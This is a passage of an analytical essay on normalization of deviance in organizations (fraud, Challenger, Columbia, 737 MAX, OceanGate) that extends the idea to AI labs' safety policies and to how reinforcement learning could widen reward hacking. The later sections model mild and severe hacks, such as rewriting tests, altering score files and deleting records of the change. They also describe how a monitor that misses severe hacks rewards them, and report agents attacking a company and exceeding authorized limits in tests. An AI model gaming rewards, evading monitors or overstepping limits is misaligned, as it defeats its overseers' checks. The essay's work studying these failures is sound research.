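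Veterans may teach newcomers to accept corruption by encouraging them to blame their doubts on inexperience and by praising corrupt behavior as "aggressive" or "loyal." They may ostracize anyone who keeps resisting until that person quits. Corrupt groups may also prefer to hire friends, relatives or people who have worked in corrupt businesses. Hiring and quitting could fill an office with people who tolerate fraud even if nobody's standards changed, just as the average theft grows when only the bolder thieves continue.

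*Boiling the Frog Slowly* (Suh, 2018) analyzed accounts by executives who had taken part in fraud and found that they typically described their involvement as a series of small steps, shaped by the people around them. These accounts have the same weakness as Stapel's memoir, since people seem less guilty if they became involved in fraud gradually.

### Drift without bad intentions

The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen was mainly concerned with people who mean no harm. In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), he pictures work as a space with three boundaries. Beyond the first the company goes out of business, beyond the second the staff have more work than they can manage, and beyond the third the work is unsafe. Managers press for efficiency and workers look for easier ways to do their jobs, so both move away from the boundaries they notice every day and toward the safety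 boundary, which they rarely see.

Layers of protection can make this movement harder to detect. Suppose a hazard arises once a year and causes an accident only if two independent checks both miss it. If each check misses one hazard in 100, the crew can expect one accident in 10,000 years. Dropping one check raises the risk a hundredfold, to one accident in 100 years. But a crew that drops it still has about an 82 percent chance of working 20 years without an accident.

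One department's safety can also depend on shortcuts in another. Rasmussen's example is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987, killing 193 people. His diagram of the causes includes the ship's stability, excess cargo and passengers, the design of the berths, time pressure and the crew's working patterns. Different people made the decisions behind these conditions at different times, each trying to keep their own part of the business cost-effective, and none of them could easily see how their decisions combined. Rasmussen thought that without its immediate cause, such an accident would very likely have happened later from another cause.

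Rasmussen did not regard every departure from the rules as misconduct. Written instructions cannot anticipate every situation, and civil servants can go on strike by following them to the letter. *Risk management in a dynamic society* therefore recommends making the safety boundary visible and letting workers practice near it. Widening the safety margin may achieve less, because people adapt to the extra room, and a safety campaign works only while the pressure continues. Ashforth and Anand put more emphasis on ethics audits, confidential hotlines and holding people accountable for how they reach their targets. A hotline can help only when someone suspects a problem, and a crew close to an accident may not.

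*Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* describes a computer simulation in which Rasmussen's assumptions produce the drift he predicted. The simulation cannot show that real companies meet those assumptions.

In his 2000 book *Friendly Fire*, former US Army officer Scott Snook developed the related idea of "practical drift," in which local practice slowly moves away from written procedure. He used it to explain an accident in April 1994, when two American fighter jets shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. Fighters were supposed to enter the area before other aircraft, but helicopter crews had routinely been going in earlier. The helicopters were also using the wrong identification code for the area, so one of the fighters' electronic checks failed.

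Practical drift, like most of what Rasmussen describes, concerns honest error. But Rasmussen attributes the danger to cost and workload, which push everyone toward the same boundary, while Snook attributes it to groups adapting separately. Their habits can be harmless until the groups meet and each expects the others to follow the written plan.

### Columbia and the 737 MAX

NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, on February 1, 2003. A piece of insulating foam from the fuel tank had punctured the front edge of a wing during launch, and the shuttle broke apart on its return, killing all seven people aboard. *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* (Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues, 2023) summarizes the official investigation, which found that foam had come off the tank on at least 30 earlier missions. NASA originally classed the loss of foam as an in-flight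 anomaly but downgraded it to an "action item" only months before the disaster.

The downgrade is fairly good evidence of normalization, because the official category changed while the foam kept falling. But Columbia adds little evidence about how common normalization is, since it happened in the same NASA program as Challenger. It does show that the reforms after 1986 were not enough to prevent a similar pattern.

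Sedlar and colleagues also describe a 2013 study by Robin Dillon, Catherine Tinsley and others, who traced the anomalies that NASA reported on shuttle missions. The number of reports fell over time before each of the two disasters. Dillon and her co-authors thought this was probably because people had stopped treating some problems as anomalies, not because engineers had fixed them. The totals alone don't show which explanation is right, because reports should also fall as engineers repair a new vehicle's early faults. The foam is stronger evidence that people had stopped treating problems as anomalies, because it was still coming off when its classification changed.

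Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Barkett and colleagues trace the crashes to competition with Airbus, which had announced a new version of its A320. Modifying the 737 was faster and cheaper for Boeing than designing a new aircraft, and it would spare airlines expensive simulator training for their pilots. The modified plane's larger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down. MCAS was at first a minor system for rare, steep nose-up situations. During development, Boeing gave it more control over the aircraft and made it depend on a single sensor, judging each change acceptable.

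This looks like drift, but earlier successes probably did less to create false assurance than they did at NASA. Boeing decided on these changes before the aircraft entered service, so the designers had no long run of safe MCAS flights to reassure them. Weak oversight mattered more. Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and FAA managers overruled some of their own engineers who raised concerns.

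There is also evidence of individual wrongdoing in the crashes. In a 2021 agreement with US prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, though a jury acquitted one of them in 2022. Engineers can accept a series of design changes in good faith while colleagues mislead a regulator about the result, so one label for the whole case may hide what different people did.

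### Misstatements that had to grow

Accounting records also offer evidence about escalation, from cases that did not begin with a famous accident. In *Executive Overconfidence and the Slippery Slope to Financial Misreporting*, Schrand and Zechman (2012) examined 49 companies that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had accused of misstating their accounts. They classified 13 cases as fraud because the SEC had described personal gain as the main motive and made at least one executive give up ill-gotten money. They classified the other 36 as misreporting, where the usual motive was to meet a budget or an outside forecast.

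Schrand and Zechman argue that the misreporting cases began with optimism. An executive might make an overly hopeful accounting judgment in good faith, or might knowingly overstate profits a little because he or she expected next year's results to cover the difference. When those results fell short, the executive had to admit the overstatement or make a larger one.

The overstatements have to grow because profit recorded early is missing from the next year. Suppose a company really earns $100 million every year. In the first year it reports $110 million by recording $10 million of the second year's profit early. That leaves only $90 million for the second year, so the company has to borrow $20 million from the third to report $110 million again. In the third year it has to borrow $30 million. The amount borrowed grows even though the company reports the same profit each year and the executive's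 view of right and wrong has not changed.

| | Misreporting (36 companies) | Fraud (13 companies) |
|---|---|---|
| Typical way of inflating revenue | Recording it too early | More often inventing it |
| Median misstatement | Rose 18% in the second year and 26% in the third | No steady increase |
| Real profits after the first year | Kept falling | Leveled off, then recovered |
| Cases in which an executive went to jail | 14% | More than 45% |

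The slope therefore appears in the cases with less clear intent to deceive, but not in the frauds, which included Enron, Tyco and HealthSouth according to an earlier summary by Schrand and Zechman (2011). Those companies kept misstating their accounts after their real profits had stopped falling, so covering up poor results cannot have been their only reason.

Bad luck does not seem to explain the misreporting. Schrand and Zechman paired each of the 36 companies with one the SEC had not accused, of similar size and in the same industry. In the first year of misstatement, the median accused company's real profit fell by 38 percent, similar to the 31 percent fall in the matched group, but the accused companies reported more optimistic figures. The two groups also had similar boards and large shareholders, though these measures may miss the kinds of oversight that matter.

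The evidence that overconfident executives cause the optimism is mixed in this small sample and stronger in a larger one. Among companies with an accused executive, 61 percent scored as overconfident on a measure based on investment and financing decisions, compared with 47 percent of annual observations from other companies. That measure could also reflect fast growth or weak oversight.

Few of the cases lasted into a third year, so the figure of 26 percent is especially uncertain. The bigger limitation is that the sample contains only companies the SEC pursued. An executive who recorded $10 million early and then had a good year could have covered the gap without anyone knowing. A growing misstatement is also easier to detect than a shrinking one. The 36 cases show how small overstatements can turn into large ones, but they can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

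### What 33 studies can show

Sedlar and colleagues searched for academic papers on normalization of deviance in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, health care, rail and other high-risk work. They found 147 papers and included 33 in their review. Barkett and colleagues cite the review as having found consistent evidence of the same dynamics in every sector it examined.

That overstates what the review can show. Sedlar and colleagues searched for papers that used the phrase "normalization of deviance" or a close equivalent, and removed those that did not discuss the idea. A researcher who found that refinery workers kept to the rules would have had little reason to use the phrase, so the studies in the review were likely to be ones that had found normalization.

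The papers also varied in the strength of their evidence. The review lists 13 of the 33 as conceptual articles, and many of the others analyze accidents, malpractice claims or other incidents. Sedlar and colleagues did not use a formal tool to assess quality, because such tools do not suit conceptual papers and case studies. Their own framework links production pressure, culture and a lack of bad consequences, and they describe it as preliminary.

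A few of the studies looked at ordinary work, and these are more informative. Anjum Naweed and colleagues observed and interviewed people in the rail industry, where punctuality is a constant concern. They reported that drivers had, over time, come to interpret signals in ways that let trains move faster but made them more likely to pass a stop signal. In another study, experienced pilots said they had become used to the risks of flying in bad weather. Such studies can reveal a changing practice before an accident prompts anyone to look for it. But they are small and rely partly on people's memories of how they used to work.

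### Organizations that never had an accident

After nearly every serious accident, investigators find broken rules. Rasmussen thought they always would, because people in all kinds of work depart from written instructions. If he is right, a broken rule found after an accident is weak evidence of what caused it.

Of 1,000 hypothetical companies, 800 routinely bend their safety rules and 200 do not. If bending the rules makes no difference and 1 percent of each group has a serious accident, there will be ten accidents, and investigators will find routine rule-breaking in eight of them. If bending the rules instead triples the risk, to 3 percent, there will be 26 accidents, and investigators will find routine rule-breaking in 24.

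| | Accidents among 800 companies that bend the rules | Accidents among 200 that do not | Share of accidents with routine rule-breaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-bending is harmless | 8 | 2 | 80% |
| Rule-bending triples the risk | 24 | 2 | 92% |

Accident reports would give a similar impression whether rule-breaking is common at most companies or mainly at those that have accidents. Telling these possibilities apart would require inspecting companies that had no accident, or at least knowing what share of all companies break rules.

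Hindsight is another problem. In 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people descriptions of historical events and told some of them how the events had ended. Those who were told an ending judged it to have been more likely beforehand than those who weren't. An investigator who knows that foam destroyed Columbia will find it hard to read the earlier reports of foam as engineers did at the time, when those reports were mixed in with hundreds of other problems that never hurt anyone.

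Organizations can also correct themselves. A manager might notice that crews have been skipping a check and restore it, or show that the check was unnecessary and remove it from the rules. Neither decision would normally lead to a public inquiry. Since the 1980s, researchers on "high-reliability organizations" have studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear plants because they so rarely fail. But choosing organizations for their success creates the same problem as choosing them for their failures, because practices that seem to keep them safe may be just as common in places that fail.

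Barkett and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They chose Challenger, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the 737 MAX because investigators had documented them thoroughly. They write that the cases show how the dynamics work, "not how often they end in failure."

### A warning before the accident

A charge of drift is more convincing when someone makes it before the outcome is known. OceanGate received such warnings about the Titan, a carbon-fiber-hulled submersible it built to take paying passengers to the wreck of the Titanic. In 2018, OceanGate dismissed its director of marine operations, David Lochridge, after he raised safety concerns. The same year, members of the submersible industry drafted a letter warning that the company's experimental approach could have consequences ranging from minor to catastrophic. They wanted OceanGate to have an independent body check the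 design, as was usual in the industry.

In July 2022, people aboard OceanGate's submersible Titan heard a loud bang as it surfaced. Strain sensors showed that the hull behaved differently afterwards, but OceanGate used it again the next year. The hull imploded in June 2023, killing all five people aboard. In its 2025 report, the US Coast Guard's investigation board called the disaster preventable and found that OceanGate had used intimidation and its favorable reputation to avoid scrutiny.

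Hindsight does not easily explain the criticism of OceanGate, because the warnings about the danger were correct. The case is a weaker example of people gradually accepting deviance, because OceanGate rejected the industry's usual standard openly and early. Its chief executive, Stockton Rush, argued publicly that such rules held back innovation. The decision to keep diving after the bang looks more like the treatment of damaged O-rings, because the company had evidence that something had changed and carried on.

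People also remember the 2018 letter because its warning came true. Engineers warn about many projects that go on to work well, and those warnings rarely become famous. To learn how reliable an accusation of drift is, researchers would have to record these warnings as people make them and count how many precede an accident. Even then, a safe outcome would not show that a warning was mistaken, just as a successful Challenger launch would not have proved Thiokol's engineers wrong.

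### The same charge against AI developers

Barkett and colleagues are making a charge of this kind. They argue that the companies developing the most advanced AI systems show all four of the mechanisms they identify in past disasters:

- **Production pressure:** Companies compete to release models first, and the United States and China treat AI as a matter of national power. People who want to delay a release have to justify the delay.
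- **False assurance:** A model that passes its tests and causes no visible disaster makes it harder to demand stricter tests for the next one, although the tests may have missed the dangerous behavior.
- **Structural secrecy:** Safety researchers, product teams and executives have different information and incentives, and a team that finds a problem may lack the authority to stop a release.
- **Weak independent oversight:** The companies write their own safety policies, run the evaluations and decide whether they have complied, much as Boeing employees certified parts of their own aircraft.

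Most of this is plausible, but the same description would fit many competitive industries that have never had a catastrophe. Finding these mechanisms at a company is therefore weak evidence that it is drifting, for the same reason that finding broken rules is weak evidence about what caused an accident. "Erosion" of oversight is also a slightly misleading term for AI, where governments have only begun to build independent oversight.

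A deeper difficulty is the lack of settled standards. NASA's engineers had specified a joint whose O-rings would not erode, so anyone could later see how far practice had moved from the specification. AI developers have no comparable specification for most of the behavior that worries safety researchers, and it is often unclear whether an odd result is a warning or normal for the system. Barkett and colleagues think this makes the danger worse, because whatever the industry does becomes the standard. The lack of standards also makes the charge harder to test. The clearest measure of change they offer is the companies' written safety policies, which have dated versions.

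They propose using those versions to tell whether a company is learning or normalizing risk. If it is learning, its policy changes should follow new information about safety, whereas if it is normalizing risk, they should follow competitors' moves and the wording should become more permissive. They also suggest comparing the changes with statements by researchers who have left the companies, such as Jan Leike and Daniel Kokotajlo, both formerly of OpenAI. Those statements come mainly from people unhappy enough to leave and speak out, so they would need to be compared with the views of people who stayed.

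A change in February 2026 fits the prediction about competition. Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it promises as its models become more capable. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company had dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. By the test that Barkett and colleagues propose, this counts toward normalization. Anthropic made the change openly, though, and in one revision. Accepting more risk because rivals will not stop may be wrong, but it is closer to a calculated choice than to the drift Vaughan describes, in which people do not notice that their standard has moved.

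Later events suggest the opposite. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) reported that OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks after its agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a test. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. In September, OpenAI announced another pause after a further incident. Reuters then reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests.

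All these decisions followed bad news about safety and delayed the companies in a competitive market. Organizations should learn from warnings in this way. The shelved release is the best example, because OpenAI appears to have acted on its own test results instead of waiting for the public version to cause harm. NASA's managers had similar warnings from the damaged O-rings but kept launching. Anthropic's pause also shows that a company can weaken a written promise to stop and still stop some of its work a few months later.

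The timing test is limited because leading developers release new models so often that almost any policy change will come soon after a competitor's announcement. Researchers would have to decide beforehand how close two events must be to count as connected, and have people who do not know the dates judge whether each revision is stricter or looser. A handful of decisions by two companies in one year also cannot establish a trend.

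A pause after an incident does not rule out later drift, either. NASA grounded the shuttle for more than two and a half years after Challenger and redesigned the joint, but later came to accept foam strikes like the one that destroyed Columbia. The conditions for ending a pause may reveal more than the pause itself. Lawrence Mulloy kept a formal constraint on shuttle launches in force but waived it for one flight after another. OpenAI has said it will resume the work it paused in September only when it is confident it has additional safeguards. That places the burden of proof on the people who want to continue, as NASA's rules once did, but OpenAI will judge for itself whether they have met it.

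## How reinforcement learning could widen a behavior step by step

OpenAI and Anthropic paused parts of their training after people noticed problems. A behavior would widen step by step earlier than that, during a training run, through many small updates that nobody inspects individually. A toy model with two or three possible behaviors is enough to show what this widening would require.

### How fast a rewarded behavior grows

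Suppose a model is given one programming task and can respond in only two ways. It can try to solve the problem, which always fails and earns a reward of 0, or it can rewrite the tests so that they always pass, which earns a reward of 1. Before training, it rewrites the tests in 1 percent of rollouts.

The easiest update to work through is the natural policy gradient, a version of reinforcement learning that measures the size of each step by how much the probabilities change. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) shows that if each behavior has its own adjustable score, the update takes a simple form:

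new probability = old probability × e^(η × advantage) / Z

The advantage is the behavior's reward minus the policy's current average reward, η is the step size, and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. To get the odds of hacking, divide the probability of hacking by the probability of an honest attempt. Z and the average reward are the same for both behaviors, so they cancel. Taking the natural logarithm, as *Elementary Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024) does for single probabilities, leaves a rule that depends only on the step size and the two rewards:

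change in log-odds per step = η × (reward for hacking − reward for an honest attempt)

With a step size of 0.1, the log-odds of the hack rise by 0.1 at every step. They start at ln(0.01/0.99), or about −4.6, and reach 0, which is a probability of 50 percent, after about 46 steps.

| Step | Share of rollouts that hack |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 20 | 7% |
| 30 | 17% |
| 46 | 50% |
| 60 | 80% |
| 92 | 99% |

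Other update rules reinforce rare behaviors more slowly. An ordinary gradient multiplies its update to each behavior by that behavior's probability, so a behavior that almost never happens barely becomes more likely. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method for training language models, partly makes up for this. It runs several rollouts of the same task, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards differ. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) shows that when rewards are 0 or 1, a success has a weight of √((1 − p)/p), where p is the current success rate. At a success rate of 1 percent, the weight is about 10.

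| Update rule | Gain in log-odds per step | Approximate steps from 1% to 50% | Approximate steps from one in a million to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural gradient | 0.1 | 46 | 138 |
| Ordinary gradient with GRPO's weights | 0.2 × √(p(1 − p)) | 100 | 10,000 |
| Ordinary gradient | 0.2 × p(1 − p) | 540 | 5 million |

A step size of 0.1 means something different in each row, so it is more useful to compare columns within the same row. Making the hack 10,000 times rarer triples the time under the natural gradient, but multiplies it by about 100 with GRPO's weights and by about 9,000 with the ordinary gradient.

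### Finding a rare behavior

These calculations use the true average reward of each behavior, even one that appears in only one in a million responses. Real training estimates these averages from rollouts, so it can't strengthen a behavior that no rollout contains. *Nearly Minimax-Optimal Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient* (2026) notes that even with exact averages, the natural gradient leaves a behavior with zero probability at zero. Language models give almost any text some tiny probability, so whether training can strengthen a rare behavior depends on whether there are enough rollouts for it to appear.

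Suppose a severe hack, such as breaking into the scoring system, has a probability of one in a million per rollout. The chance that it turns up at least once in 10,000 rollouts is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 1%.

If learning a milder hack raises the probability of the severe hack to one in a thousand per rollout, the same 10,000 rollouts should contain the severe hack about ten times, and the chance that it appears at least once is about 99.995 percent. In this stepping-stone argument, the mild hack matters because it makes the severe one likely enough to appear in sampling.

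Whether a hack needs a stepping stone also depends on the size of the run. The training runs behind SimHack, a simulator that Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) built to predict when hacking takes over, used 256 rollouts per step by default, so 10,000 rollouts would take about 39 steps. A run of 10 million rollouts would probably include a one-in-a-million hack about ten times without any stepping stone. The argument therefore applies to behaviors that are rare relative to the number of rollouts, and fewer behaviors are that rare in a larger run.

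A behavior that appears only once can have a large effect on training. In a GRPO group where each rollout is rewarded only as a success or a failure, the weight on a success is the square root of the ratio of failures to successes, according to *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026). One success among 16 rollouts gets a weight of about 3.9, while each of the 15 failures gets about −0.26. But the weight depends on what the other rollouts earned. If those 15 all earned full reward through a milder hack, the severe hack gets a weight of zero because its reward is no higher than theirs.

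### What makes a stepping stone

Rewarding a mild hack can make a severe one less likely. In the toy model, where each behavior has its own score, any probability the mild hack gains comes from the other behaviors. If the mild hack rises from 1 to 99 percent and the severe hack's odds relative to honest work stay the same, the severe hack's probability falls from one in a million to about one in 100 million.

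The behavior can widen from one hack to the other only if the two have something in common. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* also analyzes policies whose behaviors share features, so that a larger weight on one feature raises the score the policy gives to every behavior that has it. In a language model, "look for the files that determine the score" could act as such a feature.

Shared steps offer a concrete example. Suppose a severe hack takes six unusual choices in a row:

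1. Look for the scoring files.
2. Open them.
3. Work out how the program calculates the score.
4. Gain permission to change the files.
5. Change the score.
6. Delete the record of the change.

If the model makes each choice one time in ten, it makes all six about once in a million rollouts. Opening the files and tailoring an answer to the scoring formula takes only the first three choices, so it happens about once in a thousand rollouts. Once training makes those three nearly certain, the probability of the severe hack rises to about one in a thousand, because only the last three choices are still unlikely. This assumes that training doesn't change the probability of those last three. But each rewarded rollout that submits its answer after the third choice also reinforces stopping there, which could make the severe hack less likely again.

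Even with shared features, the severe hack can rise only so far on the same task. If both hacks benefit equally, the ratio between them stays the same. For example, if the severe hack starts at one in a million rollouts and the mild one at 1 percent, the severe hack will still be 10,000 times rarer when the mild one appears in nearly every rollout.

The severe hack must also earn more reward than the mild one, or earn reward on tasks where the mild one fails. When both earn a reward of 1, the natural gradient doesn't change their relative odds. Mroueh's solution for GRPO has the same property, because it multiplies the probability of every successful response to a task by the same factor. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a measured reward hackable if some change of policy can raise it while lowering the reward the designer wanted. Replacing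 a mild hack with a severe one that earns the same measured reward lowers the reward the designer wanted without raising the measured one, so the measured reward doesn't push the policy toward the severe hack.

A small difference in reward changes behavior slowly. If the severe hack gets a reward of 1.1 and the mild one gets 1, the log-odds between them shift by 0.01 per step, and a severe hack that starts a thousand times rarer needs about 690 steps to become as common as the mild one. On a task where the mild hack gets 0 and the severe one gets 1, it needs about 69 steps.

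### When training stalls

A mild hack that works every time can stop the widening. If all 16 rollouts in a GRPO group earn a reward of 1, the average is 1, every advantage is zero, and the group contributes nothing to the update. In *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, He, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that 28 to 45 percent of training batches collapsed this way when they trained models of various sizes on mathematics problems. Those figures include groups where every answer was wrong, which also produce no signal, and the experiments were not about hacking.

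The stall develops gradually. When the mild hack succeeds 90 percent of the time, every rollout succeeds in about 19 percent of 16-rollout groups. At a 99 percent success rate, that share rises to 85 percent. Most of the remaining groups contain one failure, which gets a weight of about −3.9, so the last updates before the stall make the mild hack even more reliable.

Developers have a reason to remove stalls, because collapsed groups waste computation. A method by He and colleagues adds invented reward values to the comparison so that a uniform group produces a signal again, and they report accuracy gains of 4 to 6 percentage points. If every rollout in a group hacked successfully, the method would keep reinforcing all of them equally, without favoring severe hacks over mild ones.

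Three ordinary events could restart widening after a stall: a patch, a harder set of tasks, or a new training environment.

Suppose developers patch the flaw that the mild hack exploits. At first, almost every rollout still tries that hack and earns 0, so most groups give no training signal. The first behavior to succeed gets a large weight. If honest solutions appear in 1 percent of rollouts and the severe hack in 0.1 percent, and both always earn 1, the natural gradient preserves their ten-to-one ratio and honest work ends up at about 91 percent. But if honest attempts succeed only one time in five, the severe hack gains 0.08 in log-odds per step on honest work and catches up in about 29 steps. So patching a hack is safest when honest solutions usually succeed.

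According to *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO learns mainly from tasks at the edge of a model's ability, where some rollouts succeed and others fail. Making tasks harder produces these mixed results on some tasks where every rollout used to succeed. If the mild hack no longer works there, the severe hack may be one of the few behaviors that earn reward. Harder tasks can also make hacking more common without further training. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) gave five already trained models text games with planted opportunities to cheat. In most combinations of model and game, the models cheated more as the games got harder, for example when a Wordle game allowed fewer guesses.

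A new environment may block the mild hack but leave a more serious one open. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), describes hacks that persist when their surface form changes. A habit such as looking for the scoring files could therefore continue after the trick that first earned reward stops working.

### Honest solutions and penalties

The mechanism can also run in reverse, because reinforcing honest work leaves less probability for hacking. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two small models on programming problems and let them overwrite the function that tested their code. The models could earn a reward of 0.5 for code that compiled and another 3 for passing every test.

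In about the first ten training steps, the models rewrote the tests in many rollouts, but their own solutions usually failed even the rewritten tests. The models then shifted toward honest attempts, which often failed because the problems were hard. After about 25 steps they returned to hacking, this time replacing the tests with print statements that always passed. Wu and Tang saw the same pattern in five repetitions with each model.

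Wu and Tang also tested what drove the return to hacking. Given easier problems, one model kept solving them honestly, but the other, which solved fewer, still went back to hacking. When the researchers limited how many correct solutions could count toward each update, both models returned to hacking sooner. This is good evidence that training shifts toward hacking when reward for honest solutions is scarce. The evidence for stepwise widening is weaker, because the early hacks mostly failed and the later ones did the same thing more effectively without being clearly more serious.

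A penalty can favor honest work directly. Wu and Tang identified a pattern of internal activity associated with shortcuts and reduced the reward of rollouts in which it was strong. They did this before GRPO compared the rollouts in each group. In a stalled group, where every rollout earns full reward, such a penalty would make the rewards differ again and favor the rollouts in which the pattern was weakest.

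The same arithmetic shows how a penalty might backfire. Suppose a monitor subtracts 0.5 from the mild hack's reward but never detects the severe one. The severe hack then earns 1 while the mild hack earns 0.5, and the severe hack's log-odds against the mild one rise by 0.05 per step. Even if the severe hack starts out a thousand times less likely, it can become as likely as the mild one in about 138 steps. A monitor that catches only familiar hacks could therefore create the difference in reward that lets the behavior widen.

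Developers can also penalize the policy for moving away from its original probabilities. Mroueh finds that the success rate then settles at a stable level above where it started. His formula implies that a hack that starts at 1 percent would settle at about 3 percent with a penalty strength of 5, but at nearly 100 percent with a strength of 1. Deng and colleagues used a strength of 0.001 by default and He and colleagues used no penalty, so these settings would do little to hold back a rewarded hack.

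### Comparison with the human mechanisms

In people, moral disengagement removes self-blame, but the reinforcement learning update contains only probabilities and rewards, so it has no self-blame to remove. A model trained on human writing can still produce excuses while it works on a task. If rollouts that include excuses earn more reward, training will strengthen the excuses along with the hack. This could lead to a severe hack, but the same update can also produce one without excuses.

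Through emotional adaptation, people feel less discomfort about an act as they repeat it. In the toy model, repetition alone has no effect, because the update responds to differences in reward. If every attempt in a group earned the same reward, a model could perform the same hack a thousand times without changing the hack's probability. An experimenter could tell the two processes apart by letting a model repeat a hack that earns no more than honest work.

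Some people offered a large bribe more readily than a small one followed by a large one, perhaps because each recognizable wrong threatens their self-image and causes a fixed amount of discomfort. The reinforcement learning update has no term for this discomfort, but a monitor could add a similar penalty. If the monitor subtracts the same amount of reward for every forbidden action it detects, one serious hack loses less reward than two minor ones, so training would favor going straight to the serious hack.

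**Learning that nobody checks** is the closest match, since both the thief and the model repeat what worked. A person can conclude from one unpunished theft that a different theft would also go unpunished, but in the toy model, success with one hack gives no information about another. A real model can generalize from one hack to another only through what its behaviors have in common.

**Near misses.** People who rated the manager of a space mission gave him too much credit for luck. A scoring program that checks only the test result makes a similar mistake every time a hack escapes detection, because it gives the hack the same reward as a correct solution. NASA's engineers could at least examine the burned seals after a safe flight, but the program checks nothing beyond the result.

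**Customs that newcomers inherit.** New employees learn an established practice from colleagues. A later version of a model can start from the earlier version's weights (the internal values that training adjusts) and inherit its habits without any persuasion. The people who run the training can also come to accept minor hacks as normal. If they see such hacks every week and stop repairing the scoring in response, the hacks would keep earning reward for longer.

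### Past acts in the weights and in the record

People carry memory and habit together, but in a language model they are separate. A finished training episode can affect later ones only through the weight update that follows it, and the model does not remember the episode unless someone puts a record of it into a later prompt. Within one long task, the weights usually stay fixed, but the text of everything done so far remains available as input. A file path the model found earlier, or a note that the tests no longer check anything, can make the next hack easier.

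Roth and colleagues studied the shorter of these time scales. They had five models play ten games of Wordle in a row, with a full record of earlier games, and hid a file containing the solution. Two models never opened the file. The other three often needed several games to find it, but after one hack they almost always hacked again, and Roth and colleagues call hacking "addictive."

That word overstates what the experiment can show. A model that has found the file knows where it is, so using it again takes much less effort. The runs that include a first hack are also the runs in which the model was already more willing to hack. A better comparison would give some models the file's location without any record of a hack, and others a record in which an earlier player had used the file. The later hacks also repeated the first, so the experiment doesn't show whether models move on to worse ones.

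The two time scales can reinforce each other during training. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* explains that GRPO gives every part of a rollout the same advantage. Suppose a model reads the scoring files, uses what it found to change its score, and earns full reward while the rest of the group fails. The update makes the model more likely to read the files, to change its score, and to go from the first to the second. It also reinforces any honest work in the same rollout. The model then starts the next task more likely to repeat the escalation.

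### Telling a staircase from a jump

A severe hack could also become common without milder hacks serving as stepping stones. The model might find the severe hack directly by chance, and training would then reinforce it. Or rewarding a mild hack might make many kinds of misconduct more likely at once, as in emergent misalignment. These two explanations and the stepping-stone explanation lead to different predictions.

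| Test | Stepwise widening | Sudden jump | Broad shift of character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only the mild hack, and measure the probability of the severe one | Rises before the severe hack earns any reward | Does not rise | Rises |
| Measure unrelated misconduct, such as lying to a user | Little change | Little change | Rises too |
| Never reward the severe hack | It stays fairly rare | It stays rare | It may become common anyway |
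| Remove the mild hack from the start | The severe hack arrives later or never | No delay | No shift, if the mild hack was its cause |

The first test would track the probability that a language model assigns to a written-out severe hack. Researchers can calculate this probability even if no rollout has ever contained such a hack, so they could detect a rise from one in a million toward one in a thousand. Experiments on people lack an equivalent measurement. Because the same hack can be written in many ways, researchers would need a varied set of examples. They could also give the model the first few steps of each hack and count how often it continues the hack.

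The shape of a graph is less informative. Skalse and colleagues note that reward hacking can set in suddenly, and cite experiments in which the intended reward collapsed while the measured reward kept rising. But in the toy model, the hack's frequency rises from 7 to 80 percent in 40 steps, which looks abrupt on a graph even though its log-odds rise by the same amount at every step. Plotting log-odds would help, as would recording how long the severe hack takes to appear. If its probability stays at one in a million, it will take about 3,900 steps on average to appear in a run with 256 rollouts per step, whether or not the mild hack is common. If the mild hack raises that probability a thousandfold, the severe hack will take about four more steps on average.

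Tests of finished models hint that different kinds of cheating may not come from a single underlying character. In two-player games, Roth and colleagues let models read their opponent's hidden instructions or insert text into the opponent's input, which is arguably worse. GLM-5.1 read the instructions in 60 percent of runs and inserted text in 5.7 percent, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 34.3 and 31.4 percent, respectively. A single general willingness to cheat would not easily produce both patterns. However, the models were trained differently, so the comparison cannot show how either behavior developed.

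The accounts can also be true together. A broad shift could raise the severe hack's probability, and reward would then strengthen it in the ordinary way. Researchers could still test whether the mild hack made a difference by training with and without it, as long as they used the same number of rollouts for both versions and repeated each several times.

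## Training experiments that test for widening

Several groups have run training experiments that bear on stepwise widening, though most set out to study something else. The experiment that most closely resembles step-by-step escalation dates from 2024 and used a model that is weak by current standards.

### From flattery to falsified checklists

McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024), in *Honesty to Subterfuge*, trained OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini on four tasks of increasing seriousness and tested it on a fifth. The model could earn a high reward in each task only by doing the following:

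1. Agree with a user's stated view on a philosophical question.
2. Give bad poems a good score, because the user wants to submit them to a graduate program.
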